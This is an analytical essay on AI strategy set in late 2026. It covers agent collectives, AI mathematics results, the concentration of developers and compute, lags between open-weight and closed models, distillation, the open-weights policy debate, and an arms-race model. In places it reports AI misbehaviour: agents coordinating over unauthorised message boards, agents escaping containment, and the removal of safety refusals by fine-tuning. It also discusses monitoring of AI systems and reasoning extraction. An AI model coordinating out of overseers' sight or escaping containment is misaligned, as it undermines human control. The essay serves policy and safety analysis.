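Such a group might have no clear arrival date, because nobody would be testing it as a single system. It could also appear suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that a group of AGIs, such as a fully automated company, could have aims that none of its members has.

*Position* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that cooperating agents generalise far better than a single scaled-up model and need much less data. But its mathematics describes systems that route tasks to different agents or pass work along a chain of steps. The result therefore depends on tasks dividing in that way, and Ngo doubted that they do.

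The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through unauthorised message boards without anyone planning it, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

### Famous theorems and ordinary failures

General models may have prevailed over narrower services, but their abilities are very uneven. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in June 2026 solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which answered one of the most important open questions in group theory. By mid-September AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about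 prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought that models were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would otherwise have produced many more results already (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). Many more results have come since, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) still describes people as choosing the problems and suggesting the first strategies. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

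Yet in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), dynomight, a blogger who does mathematics, estimated that AI made him about 50% more productive, even though it could often do hours of his work in minutes. AI would produce the same gain if it did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged.

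One explanation, from Jay Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), is that a famous theorem is an exact description of what the model has to prove, while most work has no such description. Mathematicians have checked the theorem's wording for decades, and the proof checker Lean can verify the model's proof. For other work, writing an exact description can take more effort than doing the job. Kruer says that a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as creating it.

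Kruer also claims that models generalise well only to tasks close to their training, but this fits Mollick's tests less well. Fable 5.2 worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a games console, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it on the first try. But when Mollick asked for an engaging website about a famously difficult literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model corrected each fault within minutes of being told about it, but had identified none of them itself. These are one user's tests, but they fit the part of Kruer's explanation about judging whether a result is good.

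### What "AGI first" can mean

Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Whether AGI or superhuman services come first depends on what AGI means. General systems have already come first if AGI only has to be able to attempt almost any intellectual task, but if it has to do nearly all of them as well as people, superhuman ability in particular fields has come first.

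The effect of this on the time to respond depends on which ability comes early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone expects AI to become superhuman at hacking and generally competent in year 5, but the hacking arrives in year 2. People then have three years less to prepare for the hacking, although it gives them three years' notice of general competence. The agent's other weaknesses may not protect them, because a criminal can choose the target and notice when the agent goes wrong. The models that beat AISI's hardest test network are therefore dangerous even if they still fail at ordinary office work.

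Superhuman mathematics does less direct harm, so if it arrives early, it mostly gives people more warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that computer scientists used to say they would panic once AI agents escaped containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and he complains that people keep choosing a new sign to wait for.

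Superhuman AI research could shorten the time most, because it might quickly produce whatever abilities are still missing. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. If he is right, AI's abilities could stay uneven even after AI research is fully automated.

### One system's goals or the interaction of many

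Ngo thought that safety researchers should concentrate on single agents even if services came first, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. Agents seemed much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and a large risk is easier to reduce by a given amount. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths.

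The success of foundation models strengthens his case, because a flaw in one model can spread to every service based on it. It also weakens one of Drexler's main safeguards, having different systems check each other. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those faults get past both. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, nearly 10% do.

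But testing one copy of a model can't show what hundreds of copies will do together. Tomašev and colleagues want developers and regulators to watch for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. This monitoring is worth starting now because companies already run agents in large teams.

The choice between general models and separate services also affects who can control access. If hacking were a separate service, a government could restrict it to licensed security firms and leave translation open to everyone. With a general model, the provider has to screen requests, check who the customer is or train the model to refuse, and anyone who gets past these barriers can still use the ability. A small model trained only to translate has much less for an attacker to unlock.

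Limits on what an AI system can access work for both general agents and narrower services. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents get outside information only through approved channels, and that a person check their payments, messages and code before these affect the real world. But those checks would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive to customers.

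## How concentrated the leading developers are

Checks like these restrain the strongest AI only if every organisation that can build it adopts them. In December 2026 the companies with the best public models were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. A looser standard would add Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers as well, and Moonshot AI, in Beijing, which is about three months behind the best public model. All of these companies depend on a few chip owners, even fewer chip suppliers, and what governments allow.

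### Who could act alone and who could block others

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceX 0.6 million. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI. Each of the five could train a large model independently, and being ahead would not by itself let any of them stop the others.

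The companies that own the chips have more power to block a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that lost its contract with one of them would have few other companies to rent from.

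Google comes closest to being able to act alone. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it owns about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is in TPUs, which it designs itself. However, Google rents some of its capacity to other companies.

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that other companies buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, including Nvidia's and Google's. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Nvidia could favour some customers over others, but Epoch AI notes that four or five of them supply about half its data-centre revenue, so it can't easily refuse them. TSMC and ASML don't build frontier AI, but either could stop developers from adding computing power. The effect would take time because existing chips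 would keep working. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer that missed a year of deliveries would end the year with a quarter of the computing power it had planned.

The United States leads other countries in AI. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 was American. The US government can block foreign developers through export controls on chips, and it has also used export controls on American developers. Lawfare reported that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But the United States would struggle to act alone because it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. China has fewer ways to block American developers, though it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. It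 could still defeat a global limit on AI by refusing to join, because its developers are close enough behind American developers to continue the work.

### Measuring the lag

We can measure how far behind a developer is by counting the days since a leading model first reached the score of that developer's model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points.

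| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag rose from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed since Moonshot released the weights. Any follower's lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so a lag measured just after a release looks much shorter than one measured just before the next.

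Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot, because the leaders improve in steps. Kimi scored only 14 points more than Ergo, enough to match it with a closed model released 84 days later. If Kimi had scored no higher than Claude Fable 5, its lag at release would have been at least 148 days instead of 64.

Percentage gaps are an even less reliable guide. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%. On Raschka's index, Kimi is 8% behind the leader and Ergo is 12% behind, but Ergo's lag in days is nearly twice Kimi's.

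### Why published lags differ

Government testers have mostly reported longer lags than Raschka's 93 days for Kimi. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chooses its tests before it sees the results and keeps some secret. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

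| Measured by | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

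Part of the difference comes from which models count as the follower. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for the best open-weight models from any country, while its seven-month figure covers only Chinese models and goes back to 2023. Raschka's 93-day figure describes one unusually strong model on one day. The lag in hacking can also differ from the lag in general ability. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas a month later Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much better on some general tests than in hacking.

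The choice of tests matters most in the case of DeepSeek, whose own results put V4 Pro about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results under this rule:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be expected to solve it 39% of the time.

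DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's secret test of rewriting software in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public tests in mind. But OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, had similar scores of 73% and 41%, so PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. In either case, an estimate of DeepSeek's lag based only on public tests would be too short.

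Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. When Moonshot announced it in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its first place in front-end coding (building web pages) on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at a different skill, hacking. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into an attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

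In November, after a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. Five months is close to six, so the example is better evidence that a six-month lead isn't safe than that the lead has disappeared.

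The newest official comparison shows a smaller gap. On 9 December, Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, at about $42 per successful attack. This result doesn't put Moonshot level with every American developer, since GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten AISI's hardest network.

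### What public lags miss

Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction can go either way, because followers also hold models back:

true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 for 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30 days (both numbers are invented). The true lag at release would be 124 days instead of 64. Outsiders rarely know how long developers hold models before release. The resulting error is probably largest for the strongest models, such as Mythos Preview and "Model 2", which Anthropic kept from the general public.

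A follower can also match a leader's score without being as capable. The Decoder connects Kimi K3's poor hacking results with American accusations that Moonshot trained on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Such training might transfer everyday coding skills better than the ability to carry out long attacks, which could explain the uneven results, but the accusations don't prove that Moonshot did this.

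A lag also doesn't show how many copies of a model its developer can run. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many automated researchers. When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Others can therefore run a Chinese developer's models on a huge scale even if that developer is short of chips for its own research.

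### What narrows the field and what widens it

Cost keeps most companies from joining the leading developers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will together invest $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects their share to rise quickly. That would leave less for newcomers to rent, and it would eventually slow the leaders too, because their compute couldn't keep growing faster than chip production.

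Following takes far fewer resources than leading. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so a developer a year behind needs a third as much to reach the same level. It also knows which methods worked. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that in each later era, open-weight developers took half as long as in the previous one to match the first leading closed model. This trend rests on only two halvings, and by their account a leader pulls ahead again at the start of each era.

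Other measurements don't show the lag narrowing steadily. The lag UK AISI measured in hacking fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag of open-weight models rose from three months, in a figure published in October 2025, to four in 2026. The lag could still grow. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

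Self-accelerating research could outweigh all of this if its benefits stay inside one company. Suppose the leader's pace doubles while a follower three months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower is nine months of progress, at the old pace, beyond where the leader started. The leader reached that level after four and a half months, so the follower is now seven and a half months behind.

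The public lags don't show this yet. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, but Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Either followers sped up as well, or the leaders have been holding more back. When everyone speeds up, even a constant lag means a growing gap in ability.

### How large a leading group each view predicts

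People who expect a sudden jump in capabilities predict that a single developer will lead, but only after the jump. Several developers could be close together until one of them jumps ahead, so the short lags between developers in 2026 are weak evidence against this view.

If AI progress is continuous, a few developers should stay within months of each other, and the price of compute should keep their number small. So far, this view best fits the situation in 2026. The group could still shrink to one without any single large advance if automated research speeds up the leader more than the others.

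People who expect gradual change predict that many companies will sell similar models at low prices. This is happening with models that are a few months old, but much less with the newest ones. Change could still be gradual if only a few companies build the most advanced models, just as two companies build most of the world's large airliners without either controlling the economies that depend on air travel.

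How long rivals take to match the best models of December 2026 will help show which of these predictions is right. If none has matched them after a year, despite having enough chips, that would be evidence for a single winner. If a dozen companies have matched them by March 2027, the frontier will have become much harder for a few companies to control.

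## How open AI research is and what openness does

How fast rivals catch up depends partly on what the leaders publish and partly on what leaks. A developer can share its ideas, its code and training data, the trained weights of its models, and what it knows about their risks. Few companies are open about all four. Moonshot, for example, releases the weights of its best model, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret but publishes long reports on how its models misbehave.

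### What has closed and what has opened

AI companies share their research ideas much less openly than they used to. In 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and Google published the transformer that year. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers for six months. DeepSeek, however, still describes its training methods in some detail.

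Training data is mostly secret even when the weights are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A few public projects publish everything. A Swiss consortium, for example, released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

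Model weights have become more open. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis' index were closed, but the next four were open. In August, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. American companies have also released weights recently, including Amazon, which released Ergo.

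Information about risks is harder to track. The nearest thing to a measure is an annual index that scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and monitoring. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). About half of that drop comes from the addition of four companies with very low scores. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The other nine companies averaged just under 50. Several of the index's criteria were also stricter in 2025.

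Some of the decline in scores was real. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while most companies whose scores fell lost fewer than ten points. The share of companies willing to prepare a report for the index dropped from 74% to 30%. In 2026 leading developers disclosed more about incidents and unreleased models, but the disclosures often came late, and in METR's assessment of Anthropic, most of the best evidence had been removed.

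### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether more openness, by which he mainly meant publishing code and ideas promptly, would be good for the world. He thought it would spread existing methods faster in the short run, because another person can use an algorithm at almost no extra cost.

Over several years the effect is less clear, since a company that can't profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. But some incentives remain, because copying takes time, talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and a company can give software away to sell a related product. Bostrom concluded that one laboratory becoming more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule requiring everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

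His main worry was the last stage of development. Suppose developers can build an essential safety mechanism only once the rest of the system works, and building it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can wait that long and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it waited. A safety method that makes an AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. More rivals make this worse. If each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

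The best open-weight model of late 2026 came out 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. That gap is longer than OpenAI's two-week pause but shorter than Bostrom's six months. Still, openness can't be the main reason the race is close at the very top, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay close to one another without publishing the weights or full methods of their best models.

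Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same ideas, power depends on who owns the chips, which favours governments and large companies. He also argued that if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could help a small group win, because the group would need to add only that idea to what others have published.

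He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, since open development encourages everyone to build on the same design, with the same flaws. Having many independent powers would also make it harder to stop any one of them from releasing, say, an engineered organism that nobody could defend against. He tentatively judged that openness about science and code would increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe. People who care mainly about those alive today might disagree, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and a faster arrival of superintelligence might save some of them. AI safety researchers were also divided. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

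A developer could try to get both benefits by starting open and closing later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But Bostrom pointed out that a promise to share is not credible if the developer can reverse it.

Open weights, which were not his main subject, work differently from open ideas. Anyone who downloads a model can use it without paying to train it, but doesn't learn how to build the next one. Publishing weights therefore does more to spread the use of AI than to help rivals overtake the developer.

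### Staff, copying and theft

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. AI companies seem to keep their methods secret for less time. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model 130 days later and published its training method. Knowing that something works may be enough for a capable team to work out how to do it.

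Ideas probably spread mainly through employees. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers often move between the leading companies. Nobody has measured how much knowledge they take with them, but governments act as if it matters. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and investigated other start-ups that had moved abroad. It also reports that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies.

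The second route is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, that is 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used for the first stage of training its V3 model. So distillation can't replace that stage, but later training needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several small models with about 800,000 examples from its own larger one.

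If the accusation is right, sixteen million exchanges could therefore have helped a good deal. They can't explain everything, because a distiller has to wait until the better model is available and needs a strong model of its own to train. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures in October. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning.

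Theft has left the least evidence. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was working with Chinese start-ups. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta offered them to selected researchers. No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed, but skilled thieves might not be detected. Theft has probably contributed less than the other two routes so far, but it could matter most in future because stealing a model removes the whole lag at once, even if the developer has never released that model.

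### The argument over open weights

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that finds criminals using its hosted model can close their accounts or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control when they publish the weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because users can train the refusals away. In 2023 researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

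Hardware somewhat limits who can run open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Slightly weaker models need less. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

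Supporters of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, cites a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which found that open language models had added very little to documented risks. He also cites Florian Brand's argument that people regularly get past the safeguards of closed models, and that this already does real damage. Earlier fears proved exaggerated. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it could be misused, then reported no strong evidence of misuse.

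Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measuring it one release at a time can hide a large cumulative increase. If each new open model raises an unskilled attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the one before, each release looks harmless next to its predecessor, even though ten releases raise the chance by 30 points.

The 2024 finding is also out of date for hacking. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos was available only to certain "trusted" American organisations. By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, had matched Claude Mythos 5 on the UK AISI's simulated networks. Restricting Mythos gave defenders only a few months to prepare.

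Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model on their own machines without sending confidential code to a supplier. Researchers can study the model's internals, not only its outputs. Bostrom thought outside scrutiny would help safety more than capability, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. But outsiders can't learn from the weights alone what data a model was trained on or how its developer tested it. The five open-weight developers in the transparency index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half.

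The best evidence that open models give users independence comes from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A bank in Frankfurt that had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can disable a copy that someone already has, though either may be able to stop the next version.

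Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes such restrictions as a threat to competition that would drive users to Chinese AI. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) observes that none of the signatories sells a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do, did not sign.

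For most models, the benefits of releasing weights seem to outweigh the risks. The risks are greater for a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself, because defenders need time to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit. A developer could offer such a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. That would keep most of the benefits, provided its competitors did the same.

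### Policy in Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor China has banned open weights, but both have considered restricting them. In June 2026, a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Mozilla says the US government also debated banning open-weight models over the summer and decided against it. In October, Zhou described a narrower approach of banning government purchases of Chinese models and supporting American open-weight ones.

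American open-weight models were at first exempt from the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the US government might review them later if their abilities jumped. Nine days after the White House showed companies the testing framework, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

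China has had good reasons to allow open releases. Webster lists prestige, foreign users, investors and talent, and adds that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches the internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China might. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for better safeguards against loss of control.

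Officials had by then talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing. If Beijing stopped approving such releases, foreign users could still run the open models they had already downloaded, but they would have to depend on Chinese servers for newer versions.

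### Publishing safety work without capability methods

A developer can be open about some things and not others, though much of this dispute treats openness as a single choice. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance. A company can describe how its agents escaped a test, or how it caught them, without explaining how it trained them. If a rival then adopts a better monitoring method, everyone is safer, including the company that invented it.

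The line between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw when a safety method also makes a better product. Christiano and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as alignment research. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns from their preferences. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The same method then made ChatGPT possible. Anyone deciding in 2017 whether to publish it as safety research would have had trouble foreseeing that use.

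A model's written reasoning raises a similar problem. Outsiders could use it to check whether the model was planning something it shouldn't, but it is also what distillers most want to copy. Giving it to vetted researchers under contract would still allow some of this checking.

Deciding whether to publish evidence about capabilities is harder still. Governments and the public need it to prepare, but rivals can learn from it what is possible, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests how much that knowledge alone can help them. Bostrom warned that such evidence might intensify the race and show a government exactly when to nationalise a project. A reasonable test is whether a competent rival could build a better model after reading the document. By that test, companies could publish most capability scores and nearly all incident reports, but not the details of a new training method. Companies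 have a commercial reason to apply the test too strictly, so someone outside the company should read the full text and say publicly whether the omissions were justified.

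## Whether there is an arms race

People disagree about whether there is an AI arms race, and evidence about capabilities can intensify a race only if one exists. Companies that compete for customers and countries that want new industries hurry even without an arms race. For example, if Google and OpenAI both train larger models because chips have become cheaper, that is ordinary competition. In an arms race, each side speeds up or cuts safety because it expects the other to do so, as OpenAI would if it shortened its safety tests because it expected Google to release a model first.

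A developer that hurries to please its customers will keep hurrying whatever its rivals promise, so only regulation or liability will slow it. One that hurries out of fear might be willing to slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. The most useful evidence is therefore evidence of motives, which includes the reasons people gave when they made a decision and what they did when a rival slowed down.

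One side can race against a rival that isn't racing. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model of an AI race, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

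- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, that is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning.

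Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen *s*, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *es* is larger than Δ, so the highest level of safety the leader can afford is

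*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could be perfectly safe.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), again up to 1. The model then gives these risks of disaster when μ is 4:

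| Teams | Enmity | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if they know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 45% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams, more enmity and more information each make a disaster more likely, and it calls the effect of information surprising. A team without information can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Risk also rises when skill matters less, which the paper represents with a lower μ. For two bitter and fully informed rivals, the risk is 23% when μ is 4 and 67% when μ is 1.

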